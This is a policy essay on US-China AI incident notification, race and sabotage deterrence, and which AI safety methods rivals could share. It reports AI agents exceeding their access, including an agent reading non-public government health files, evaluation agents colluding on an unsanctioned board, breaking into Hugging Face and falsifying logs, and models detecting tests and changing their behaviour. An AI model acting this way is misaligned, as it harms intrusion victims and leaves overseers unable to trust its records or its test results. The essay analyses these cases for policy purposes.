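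The NSCAI recommended something close to this. It wanted the Pentagon to design advanced autonomous weapons with standard features that stop unauthorized people from using them or reprogramming them by changing important settings. But it proposed this as a way to prevent the spread of such weapons, and it was thinking mainly of thieves and terrorists. It did not propose giving the features to China in that recommendation.

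A lock is also easier to picture on a weapon than on the AI inside it. An armed drone could require a code before it fires, as a nuclear bomb does. An AI model is a large file of numbers and the software that runs it, so a code check might be a few lines of software that anyone with full access could delete. An AI equivalent of the later nuclear locks would have to leave the model useless to anyone who removed the lock. Even a perfect lock would not stop a model from misbehaving after an authorized person had switched it on.

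This proposal has made the least progress. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was close to what the NSCAI had asked for, but neither leader offered the other a device to enforce it. No AI lock has become simple and recognized enough for an American official to recommend it to a rival in a speech.

Horowitz and Scharre identify a drawback of sharing that applies both here and to common testing standards. Better testing makes a rival's weapons less likely to go wrong, but also more likely to work in a war. They do not claim to know whether weapons accidents or more effective enemy weapons are the greater danger. The answer presumably depends on the method shared, since advice on recalling a drone that has lost its radio link helps an enemy less than advice on improving the drone's targeting.

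### The 1971 duty applied to an AI agent

A recent incident can serve as a test case for a notification duty. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that can carry out computer tasks by itself, reached non-public files on an Australian government health portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September.

Suppose the United States and Australia had copied the central duty of the Accidents Measures Agreement and changed as little as possible:

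> Each government will immediately notify the other of an accidental, unauthorized or otherwise unexplained AI incident that could create a risk of war between them.

This would have required no action, because an agent reading health files was not going to start a war between Australia and the United States. The incident fell so far below the threshold that nobody would have had to decide whether the access was unauthorized or how quickly to report it. A usable duty needs a lower threshold, and the drafters would also have to define several terms that mattered less for nuclear explosions.

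| Term | The 1971 approach | The difficulty in the Australian case | A possible definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | An unexplained event involving a possible nuclear detonation | The agent may have damaged nothing | An AI system does something that its operator did not authorize |
| Threshold | A risk of nuclear war | There was no such risk | Entry to another government's non-public data, or serious harm to people or essential services |
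| Deadline | "Immediately" | Nobody at the company knew until August | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to think an incident has occurred, then 24 hours for its government |
| Who reports | The government | The company knew first | The developer tells its own government, which tells the other one |

Each definition leaves room for dispute. An agent can get into a private file by guessing a password or by following a link that an official carelessly left public. The possible definition covers both if the operator did not authorize the access. But a developer might argue that it told the agent to search the web and never specified which pages it could open. The drafters would have to say whether such a general instruction counts as authorization.

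The threshold has to exclude trivial cases as well. Ruhl notes that a public database of AI incidents already has thousands of entries. If governments reported every wrong answer and minor breakdown to each other, officials would soon stop reading the reports. Limiting the duty to cases that involve government data or serious harm would reduce the number of reports, though it would leave out an AI agent that entered a private hospital's records and did no damage.

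The new duty would apply to the Australian case if OpenAI had not authorized the access. The agent reached the files 32 to 91 days before the company found out, and the company then took 10 to 40 days to tell the government. These ranges are based only on the months in which the access and its discovery took place. Under the deadlines in the table, the government would have heard within four days of the discovery, 6 to 36 days sooner than it did.

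The deadlines would not have shortened the earlier delay. A deadline that runs from when the developer finds out gives a company no reason to look, and may discourage it from looking. Counting from when the agent enters the system would be unfair to a company that could not have known. The agreement would therefore also need to require companies to keep records of what their agents do and check those records at set intervals. The 1971 agreement did not need such a requirement because both governments had already built warning systems to watch for missiles.

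The message should tell the other government which system the agent entered, what it read or copied, whether it still has access, and whether anyone ordered the intrusion. None of this requires the developer to reveal how the model works. But the message does show the recipient where its own security failed, so it should be sent over an encrypted link.

Sending the report through the US government delays it by up to a day, and OpenAI could have called the Australian government directly. Some cases might justify using both channels. But a government's assurance may be necessary when the other side suspects spying, because a company cannot speak for its country's intelligence agencies. There are also wider objections to making treaties about what private developers do.

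Australia is an American ally, so the case is a test of the procedure but offers little evidence of how it would work between rivals. If the same agent had reached files on a Chinese ministry's portal, Washington would have learned from the report about a vulnerability in Chinese security, and some American officials would have wanted to use it before anyone fixed it. Beijing might have taken the notice for a cover story, since a spy agency would also like to be able to blame an intrusion on an AI's mistake. Horowitz and Scharre observe that the major powers have no clearly shared interest in restraint in cyberspace, which has made confidence-building measures there hard to design. A duty to report AI intrusions would face the same problem, because each government wants its own systems left alone and would often like to get into the other's.

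## The case that AI is too different

The governments that made the Cold War accident agreements did not expect to win a nuclear war, but leaders in Washington and Beijing may expect that whichever country gets far enough ahead in AI will stay ahead for good. A government that believes this has less reason to slow down for safety or to help its rival do anything well.

### A lead that settles the contest

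*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that advanced AI would bring a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead that its owner could turn into lasting global power. This view usually concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most intellectual work at least as well as the best people, and superintelligence, which would be far better than anyone. The paper quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of "mere months" could be enough if AI begins to improve itself quickly.

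*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to contrast this race with nuclear deterrence. Suppose a first strike costs *I* to attempt and has a probability π of destroying the rival's arsenal. Success wins a prize worth *V*, and failure brings retaliation that costs *D*. Striking pays only when

*V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π.

If *I* is 1, the damage from retaliation (*D*) is 100 and the strike's chance of working (π) is 5%, the prize has to be worth more than 1,920 for striking to be better than waiting. Doubling *D* nearly doubles that figure. Secure second-strike forces keep π low and *D* high, so waiting is the better choice.

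In the paper's model of an AGI race, the country that comes second gets almost nothing, because the winner dominates it completely. Waiting also doesn't make a catastrophe less likely, since the rival keeps developing AGI anyway. The size of the possible catastrophe therefore no longer gives either country a reason to wait.

That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that one country's restraint leaves the danger unchanged. Let *w* be the amount by which racing raises a country's chance of winning, and *r* the amount by which it raises the chance of a catastrophe. The model in effect sets *r* at zero. If *V* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm from a catastrophe, racing is worthwhile only when *wV* is greater than *rD*. For example, if *V* is 100, *D* is 1,000 and racing raises the chance of winning by 50 percentage points, it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a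 catastrophe by less than five percentage points. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race would push both sides to cut corners on safety. That would make *r* positive, though nobody knows by how much.

A positive *r* might not change a leader's mind. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that leaders may tolerate a risk of losing control of AI because falling behind a rival seems worse. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

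### Would nuclear deterrents survive?

The model also assumes the winner's dominance is complete, which would be odd if the loser could still destroy the winner's cities. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that whether nuclear arsenals survive AGI matters more than who builds it first.

If enough nuclear weapons survive, the winner of the AI race does not rule the world. It would probably do better in proxy wars, where nuclear threats are not credible. Goldstein and Salib doubt, for example, that America, having lost the race, could stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea by threatening nuclear war. But America could still deter an invasion of its own territory. The winner would remain vulnerable, so it would still have reason to care about its rival's false alarms and malfunctioning software. It might care even more than before, because a nuclear-armed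 rival that has fallen behind is likely to be nervous.

If other countries' nuclear weapons do not survive, the first country with AGI might soon have the only usable nuclear arsenal. Leaders who expect this will worry that the other side might pull ahead during a three-month program of joint testing.

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast that one way to remove an opponent's second-strike capability would be a "splendid first strike", in which the attacker finds and destroys every nuclear weapon, including those on submarines and mobile launchers. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent systems to do this with better sensors and billions of tiny drones. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* suggests that research done with AI could make such a strike feasible by the mid-2030s. Other analysts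 worry about a missile defense that lets nothing through.

Goldstein and Salib are unsure. They point out that nuclear weapons are old and simple technology, that nobody can hack a weapon that isn't on a network, and that seawater limits how far a submarine's engine noise carries. They are less confident about the systems that transmit launch orders. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such attacks even if a superintelligence planned them.

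An attacker would also need to be very sure of success. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum analysis, concludes that a large technological lead could make a disarming strike possible but not certain enough to justify the risk. By the formula above, leaving out the cost of the attempt, an attacker with a 90% chance of success would have to gain at least a ninth of what it would lose to retaliation. If retaliation would destroy thirty cities, success has to be worth more than three of them, and few leaders would make that trade in peacetime.

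China's arsenal is much smaller than the American one, so Chinese leaders have more reason to doubt that theirs would survive. Soviet leaders were in a similar position in 1963 and still agreed to the hotline.

Attempts to protect a threatened arsenal could cause accidents. Goldstein and Salib suggest that governments might let more people order a launch, or build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps cancelling them. They admit such measures would greatly raise the risk of an accidental or rogue launch. So the less secure these weapons seem, the more both sides would need accident prevention, but their leaders might be less willing to spend time on it.

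A false belief about AI capability could do much of the same damage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the mere impression of such capability could undermine nuclear deterrence. A leader who wrongly thinks his submarines are visible may still decide to use their missiles before he loses them.

### What the two governments seem to believe

Leaders can only act on a danger they recognize, so it matters whether they think that an AI lead would be decisive and that AI accidents could hurt them. Most of the evidence of what they believe comes from their public remarks, which they also make to please voters and pressure rivals.

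Remarks by American leaders in 2025 and 2026 fit the objection closely. In February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. On 13 September 2026, President Trump acknowledged a need for some regulation but worried about losing the American edge over China, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He said winning would itself help address the risks. On 26 September, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quoted him on sharing the technology with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

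Three days later, he said there would be "a winner and a loser" in AI and probably no second place. He also promised never to "stifle" a technology he thought would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, according to Mint's *Trump's AI game plan*.

Xi Jinping has sounded more cautious. At the White House on 24 September, he said China and the United States had the capability and responsibility to ensure that AI is "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing China's official news agency, reports that he repeated the point to Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November and urged the two countries to prevent AI security risks together.

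Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and Xi's words are consistent with that. But the leader of a country that is behind would probably say the same things, because it would benefit if its rival slowed down. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Xi may sincerely worry about losing control of AI and still want China to have the best AI.

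Trump's position is also more complicated than his remarks on winning suggest. In Shenzhen he again rejected anything that would "control or stifle" AI, but added that "we have to watch it". Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed there that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. If Bessent's account is right, Trump accepts that a military AI system acting on its own could be dangerous, even though he dismisses the idea of AI taking over the world.

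That limited acceptance may be enough for an accident agreement. American leaders in the 1970s could sign such agreements while still seeking a nuclear advantage, because the agreements hardly slowed that effort. Leaders who believe an AI lead is decisive have a strong reason to reject a pause or a long program of joint tests, but little reason to reject a message explaining why a drone has gone astray.

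The events of November 2026 support the same conclusion. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Washington stepped up efforts to restrict China's access to AI technology days before the Shenzhen meeting. According to the Chinese account, both sides still pledged greater cooperation on AI. In a 10 November speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent had said that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but he also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

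### The Hugging Face intrusion

The Cuban missile crisis helped turn the idea of a hotline into an agreement, and an incident in July 2026 might have had a similar effect on leaders' views of AI.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the evaluation scored them. According to a Reuters report cited by VOA, the agents also tried to hide their actions by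 falsifying logs.

In response to this and the summer's other hacks, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned on 12 September that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He called for outside scrutiny, a joint slowdown and negotiations with countries such as China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him.

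The American government was much less receptive. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that Trump called the warnings "a hoax" and that Congress remained divided and inactive. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back newer competitors. Sacks told companies frightened of their own unreleased models to slow down by themselves. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump announced an accord on AI concerns with the leaders of six technology companies at the end of September, but it was voluntary.

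Policy towards China did change. About ten weeks after the Hugging Face attack, the two governments agreed to set up the AI incident channel. The attack may have helped. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely reason to use the channel would be an agent getting into computers in either country without authorization, which is roughly what had happened. But the timing could have other explanations, such as both leaders wanting something to announce. Bessent did not say in his 10 November speech whether the channel was operating, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

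The comparison with the 1962 missile crisis is weak. Both leaders then spent days deciding what to do about a war that might have killed them. In July 2026 one company's agents broke into another company, and neither Trump nor Xi had to decide anything under threat. A closer comparison is the Goldsboro bomber accident of 1961, which gave specialists good reason to worry but led to no agreement with Moscow. The intrusion shows that a frightening incident at home need not persuade a president that the danger is real. We can't infer from it how Trump or Xi would respond if an AI system nearly brought their own forces into a fight.

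### Vulnerability to sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang give a different reason to doubt that one side can win. They argue that neither country would let the other build superintelligence, because each could sabotage the other's project first. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A government might begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb a data center. If the three are right, a lead in AI is less valuable than it looks, because a rival may stop the leading country from building superintelligence.

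*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the idea of AI deterrence. It points out that the most advanced AI projects need data centers too large and hot to hide easily underground, that security at most laboratories is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. It also acknowledges that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose.

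| | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| When a state acts | After an attack | Before its rival's project succeeds |
| What it destroys | Cities, industry and forces | An AI project |
| Whether the victim must know who did it | Usually | No, according to Hendrycks and Khoja |
| How long it has to work | Indefinitely | Some years, until governments can agree on a more stable arrangement |

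Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and colleagues object that sabotage may not deter anyone. A country that gives up its project loses much the same thing as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Suppose success is worth *V*, sabotage works with probability *s*, and a sabotaged country loses an additional *K* beyond its program. Racing is better than giving up when (1 − *s*)*V* is greater than *sK*. If *K* is zero, racing is better unless sabotage is certain to work. If *V* is 100 and *K* is 25, giving up is better once sabotage is more than 80% likely to work.

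Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a determined rival. The rival would have to spend heavily to protect its data centers, and small acts of sabotage would be a warning of worse to come. They therefore expect *K* in the formula to be well above zero. That is plausible, but a large *K* comes from escalation, and two nuclear powers bombing each other's data centers is a poor basis for safety.

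Other critics doubt that states would see the danger in time. David Abecassis argues that AI could improve itself within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put this at months or years. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether the United States or China could get far enough ahead to justify sabotage, since the two are probably only months apart. All three critics also doubt that governments have the foresight to consider such drastic measures. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that many American analysts understand the stakes and that "we should assume" Chinese analysts do too, but an assumption about analysts is weak evidence of what presidents have accepted.

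Better defenses could also make the arrangement less stable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage quietly, the only threat left would be a missile attack. Hendrycks and Khoja accordingly advise governments not to protect their AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation, but few security officials will want to leave those projects partly vulnerable.

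Even if the sabotage claim is correct, the vulnerability is different from the one that mattered in the Cold War. Fear of sabotage gives a government a reason to stop its rival's AI project, but not necessarily a reason to help that project run safely. That fear might still make an incident channel more useful. If a fire destroyed a large data center near Shanghai during a tense month, Chinese leaders would have to consider whether the Americans had started it. A third country that wanted the two to fight could also start one, much as the Soviets feared in 1970. Washington would have good reason to deny responsibility quickly and share what it knew.

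### Private developers

Cold War governments owned the weapons they promised to control, but private companies build most of the leading American AI systems. A government may not know that one of these systems has caused an incident until the company tells it. In the Hugging Face case, the victim disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. A government that relied on OpenAI would not have learned this for a week after the attack ended.

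Triolo concludes that before Washington and Beijing can agree on which incidents to share, each needs domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious ones. He expects each side to need technical staff for this work, perhaps in an existing AI safety institution.

Governments already require private airlines and shipping companies to report accidents, so private ownership is an obstacle they know how to handle. But it does mean that a domestic political fight comes before the international agreement. Trump favors "tremendous self-regulation", and The Straits Times judged significant AI safety legislation unlikely before a major incident.

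Companies also have mixed motives. Sacks argued that they face enormous liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. That liability gives them a reason to prevent an attack, but also leads their lawyers to want to say as little as possible after one. A reporting rule would probably work better if the reports couldn't be used in lawsuits. Such a rule would also be easier for Trump to accept than most AI regulation, because a company can report an accident without slowing down its research.

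### Hidden and ambiguous incidents

Seismometers and satellites can detect a nuclear explosion from thousands of miles away, but an AI agent that copies files from a ministry's server may leave no sign that outsiders can detect. Even when the ministry finds the intrusion, it may be unable to tell whether a runaway agent or a spy was responsible.

This difference is smaller than it appears, because governments could hide many nuclear accidents too. The Accidents Measures Agreement shows that rivals can promise to report such accidents, but without a documented case of a report made under it, the agreement gives little reason to think they will.

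The promise is more useful when the victim already knows something has happened and wants an explanation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The shutdown would be obvious, and the government responsible would have to decide whether to explain it before the other side drew its own conclusions.

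The explanation also has to be believable. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 50% chance that an American intrusion was an accident. If Washington would say "it was an accident" after 95% of real accidents but also after 80% of deliberate attacks, the statement should raise their estimate only to 54%. If Washington would say so after just 20% of deliberate attacks, their estimate should rise to 83%. A message would therefore be more convincing if it included information a spy would want to keep secret, such as how the agent got in and a complete list of the files it took.

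The Hugging Face agents raise a problem that Kennedy and Khrushchev did not have. If an AI system falsifies its records, its developer may pass on a false account in good faith, and the government may repeat it to a rival that has better evidence. One such mistake could damage the channel's credibility for years. Developers therefore need to keep logs that their agents cannot alter, and governments should say early what they don't yet know.

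### Talks as a contest over institutions

Some American critics think that talks themselves would give China an advantage. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make this argument in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank skeptical of arms control. They focus on Premier Li Qiang's July 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which they see as a rival to the British and American institutes that test advanced AI models. They think Beijing wants to write the rules, gain access to foreign technology and delay the country in the lead.

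Skeptics expect China to sign an agreement and then ignore it, while American courts would make American companies obey. They also think verification is almost impossible, because the same AI model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent e-mail without any visible change for an inspector to find. They would instead deny China advanced chips and the tools for making them.

Dodge and Hochberg disclose that an AI model, Claude 4.7, largely wrote the section containing the arguments about the new organization and verification. That doesn't make the arguments wrong, but the section offers little direct evidence of Chinese intentions beyond the proposal itself and China's conduct in other areas. Some of the reasoning is still sound. A government that is behind would like rules that slow the leader, and an international organization with Chinese headquarters or staff could give Beijing influence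 over standards for a long time.

The argument that AI is too different is strongest against a treaty that limits AI development or a body that sets rules for it. It is weaker against a bilateral incident channel, which would do neither and would leave export controls in place. China would gain little by signing up and then failing to report an accident. The United States would be no worse informed than without the channel, as long as it did not treat China's silence as proof that nothing had happened.

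Political motives were also common in the Cold War talks, but they did not prevent agreement. The Americans refused the Soviet clause on provocative attacks by third countries and signed the rest.

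## Whether safety methods can be shared without sharing capability

American officials could tell the Soviets about coded locks without making Soviet bombs any more powerful. AI safety methods are often harder to separate from what makes a system useful. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer, but also more useful to whoever gives the instructions, including an army.

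### Safety methods with other uses

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that earn better ratings. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) uses RLHF to illustrate "capability externalities", the gains in performance that can come with a gain in safety. RAND wrote in a January 2025 commentary on engaging China that raters could reward loyalty to Communist Party ideology as easily as respect for freedom and equality.

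The commentary describes two less direct ways for capability to leak. A test of how well a model helps with cyberattacks also gives developers a score they can train the model to raise. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work inside, is mainly meant to provide evidence that a system is safe, but a few of its discoveries have inspired more efficient model designs. Such designs are especially valuable to Chinese developers because American export controls limit their access to advanced chips.

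The old worry about giving Pakistan better locks also applies to AI, according to RAND. Chinese organizations with better "seatbelts and brakes" might drive faster. For example, the Chinese military might put a somewhat safer but still unreliable system in charge of something it would otherwise have left to officers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (lead writers Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev) favors cooperation, but it gives this worry some support because it identifies doubts about reliability and security as a leading obstacle to the use of AI agents. Removing those doubts would presumably lead militaries, as well as businesses, to use more agents.

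One reply is that skilled Chinese researchers will discover most of these methods anyway. RAND accepts some of this but thinks that even a few months' lead could matter. The reply also weakens the case for sharing. If Chinese engineers would work out a method on their own in six months, giving it to them now would make Chinese systems safer only about six months sooner, while the United States would still lose about six months of advantage.

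Much knowledge already moves between the United States and China without either government deciding to share it. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most frequent partner of American researchers on AI safety papers. Knowledge has also flowed out of China. In 2015, a team at Microsoft's research laboratory there introduced deep residual networks, a model design that greatly advanced AI.

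Rendall and colleagues are much more open than RAND to sharing technical methods. They argue that no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so every state has reason to share solutions to the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. They cite the American disclosures about nuclear locks as a precedent, and think that sharing would also signal that a state wants to avoid a race.

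RAND and Rendall and colleagues mostly worry about different dangers. If the main danger is a rogue superintelligence that would harm Americans and Chinese alike, preventing it justifies leaking some capability. Such leaks are much harder to justify if the main danger is a stronger Chinese military. Rendall and colleagues themselves expect leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests, so a complete solution to alignment would give Beijing a system that obeys Beijing. Washington would welcome that only if it thought the likely alternative was a system nobody controlled.

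RAND advises continuing to talk to Chinese experts but favoring less technical subjects, such as procedures for managing risk, "red lines" for dangerous behavior, incident reporting and how to run a safety institute. The United States might also learn from China about incident reporting, which all three of China's AI regulations at the time required in some form. RAND concedes that discussing even these subjects could encourage riskier use of AI, but it would keep the most sensitive technical details out of the conversation.

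### Bucknall and colleagues' assessment

Bucknall and colleagues offer the most systematic attempt to separate safer subjects from riskier ones. They consider four ways in which technical cooperation with a rival could go wrong:

- It could advance dangerous AI capabilities for everyone.
- It could help the rival catch up or pull ahead.
- It could expose other national secrets, such as weaknesses in a power grid.
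- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then rate these risks in four areas of work.

| Area | Advancing AI for everyone | Helping the rival | Exposing other secrets | Openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
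| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification means checking a claim about an AI system or its hardware, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Confirming that amount does not improve the model. But inspectors who visit a data center may see its security systems, and designing a check that runs on a chip may require detailed knowledge of that chip. Bucknall and colleagues point to the later Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Rivals could similarly limit an AI check to facts they have agreed to reveal.

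A rival could also hide a flaw in a jointly developed checking tool and use it to fake compliance. The paper suggests developing such tools in public and paying people who find flaws. An advantage of joint work is that each government is more likely to trust a tool it helped to build.

Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a rule for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. They get the lowest ratings because they mostly record what both sides already know. They can still be risky because governments and companies often try to shape international standards to suit themselves. The paper gives examples of Chinese companies benefiting from this, but describes Chinese misuse of the process as the exception.

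Infrastructure means the computers, software and organizations that support safety research. It gets the highest risk ratings because most of it has many uses. Researchers could use a shared computing cluster to study how models fail, but others could use it to build a harmful system. Some infrastructure is much less worrying, such as Inspect, the model-testing software from Britain's AI Safety Institute.

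Evaluations test what a model can do and how safely it behaves. Testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon requires specialist knowledge that a government would not want to give a rival. Testers also look for ways to draw out a model's best performance, which a developer can use to improve the model. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers later put the phrase in their models' standing instructions. Sharing tests for false or biased answers is less risky.

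Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are more suitable for cooperation than the other two areas, but they do not advise governments to avoid those two.

These ratings are expert judgements, not measurements of how much a rival's models improved after it received a safety method. The paper does not define how much harm counts as "moderate", the highest rating it gives, so the table can help a government rank the areas but not decide whether a risk is acceptable. All 22 authors listed affiliations outside China, and Chinese experts might have rated some risks differently, especially the risk of hidden flaws in American software.

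The paper leaves the benefits of cooperation in each area to later research, which makes the ranking harder to use. Protocols look safe partly because they share little new information. A joint test for biological weapons risk might expose more secrets but still be worth doing if it stopped one side from releasing a model that could help terrorists start a pandemic.

RAND agrees with Bucknall and colleagues about incident reporting and risk procedures. They differ more over verification. It is highly technical, but Bucknall and colleagues think it is unlikely to improve a rival's models. Their focus on what a rival could gain seems more useful than RAND's focus on how technical a topic is. Engineers can discuss how to count the chips in a building without discussing how to train a better model, while a supposedly nontechnical talk about red lines could reveal which dangerous abilities a government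 has found in its own systems.

### Revised views in 2026

The Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting in May 2026 and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from Alibaba, Huawei and Tsinghua University as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Consensus says, citing Bucknall and colleagues, that research on managing AI risks is often an "area of mutual interest", and gives some verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as examples.

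Including evaluations is a more optimistic position than the 2025 paper took. The Singapore Consensus does not explain the change, but it describes a possible remedy for some of the risks, double-blind testing. The testers could not see the model's parameters (the numbers that make it work), which would protect the model from them. The developer would not know exactly which tests they ran, so it could not train the model to pass them. The two countries would still have to write the tests together, however, so both would know what was in a biological weapons test.

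At least four people, including Bucknall, worked on both the earlier assessment and the Singapore Consensus, so the Consensus is not independent confirmation. Its most valuable addition is its Chinese contributors, whose participation shows that some experts on both sides can agree on what to study, although their governments have not committed to sharing the results.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) says researchers must still solve technical problems before countries can show each other that their AI systems have particular properties. Bucknall and colleagues had already called the available mathematical proof methods severely underdeveloped for language models. So even if joint research on verification carries little risk, it may take years to produce anything governments can use.

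None of these works measures how much capability a shared safety method passes on. Researchers could estimate it by giving the method to one of two similar teams and comparing the safety and performance of the models they build. Developers already run similar "uplift studies" to measure how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks. The result would depend on the teams' skill, since a method that helped a university group might add little to what a leading Chinese company already knew.

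### How each kind of method could be passed on

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) draws lessons for AI from Ding's finding that sharing complex nuclear safety methods required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust. One way to apply this finding is to ask what a rival would need in order to use each AI safety method. Where each method is placed below is a judgement.

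| AI case | How to pass it on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Give an AI agent only the access its task requires | Published principle | A competent engineer can apply it after reading a sentence |
| Test whether a model makes up facts in several languages | Shared test procedure | Each side can test its own models without handing them over |
| Report that an agent has entered someone else's computers | Incident format | The form describes what happened, not how the developer built the agent |
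| Check whether one AI system can be trusted to supervise another | Engineers working side by side | No settled procedure exists, and experts have to interpret odd results from particular models |
| Block requests for help with biological weapons | Keep the details secret | Anyone who knows what the safeguard catches can look for a request that it misses |

Of these methods, limiting an agent's access is the most like the simple nuclear lock. A companion report to the Singapore Consensus includes it among ten principles for managing agents and discusses relevant guidance from the United States, China and elsewhere. An American official could recommend it in a speech without revealing any secrets, but the recommendation would help only if Chinese developers followed it.

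Test procedures are hard to share because a model's score can rise without any real improvement if the questions end up in its training data. Some models also recognize when they are being tested and change their behavior. The Singapore Consensus reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, saw so much of this in Claude 4.6 that it did not consider its tests reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned. Two governments might therefore publish the method and the scoring rules but keep the questions secret.

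Agreeing on a format for incident reports requires little trust, but a completed report can expose a weakness. The first report could therefore cover only what happened and whether the danger is over, with the technical details to follow once the problem is fixed. This would make the early warning easier to send but less convincing.

Checking the AI systems that supervise other AI is probably the most valuable case in the table and the hardest to share. The Singapore Consensus says leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their companies, including in safety tests. If Chinese and American engineers worked together on checking these systems, they could compare failures that neither side could yet describe in a manual, but they would also learn how the other side's companies trained and used their best models. The American and Russian weapons laboratories managed a similar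 exchange when they were near equals and their governments were on better terms.

Some safeguards depend on secrecy even when relations are good. The Singapore Consensus cites a competition in which people found more than 60,000 ways around the protections of 19 AI systems. If a developer gave a rival the exact rules of its filter for weapons requests, a leak could help far more people get past it. Bucknall and colleagues likewise say that companies must keep secret the specific measures protecting their model weights, the files that contain a model's parameters. They suggest sharing general security standards, as countries have shared encryption standards while building their own secure systems.

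A single method can also include some parts that are safe to share and others that are not. Anyone can publish the principle that instructions for making weapons should be removed from training data, but a list of the removed documents would help terrorists find those instructions. American officials similarly separated the principle from the sensitive details when they told the Soviets about the nuclear lock.

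### Trading discoveries for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, examines whether a country that leads in AI could share some of its valuable discoveries with a country that is behind, in exchange for that country giving up the most dangerous line of research. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not using it to build weapons.

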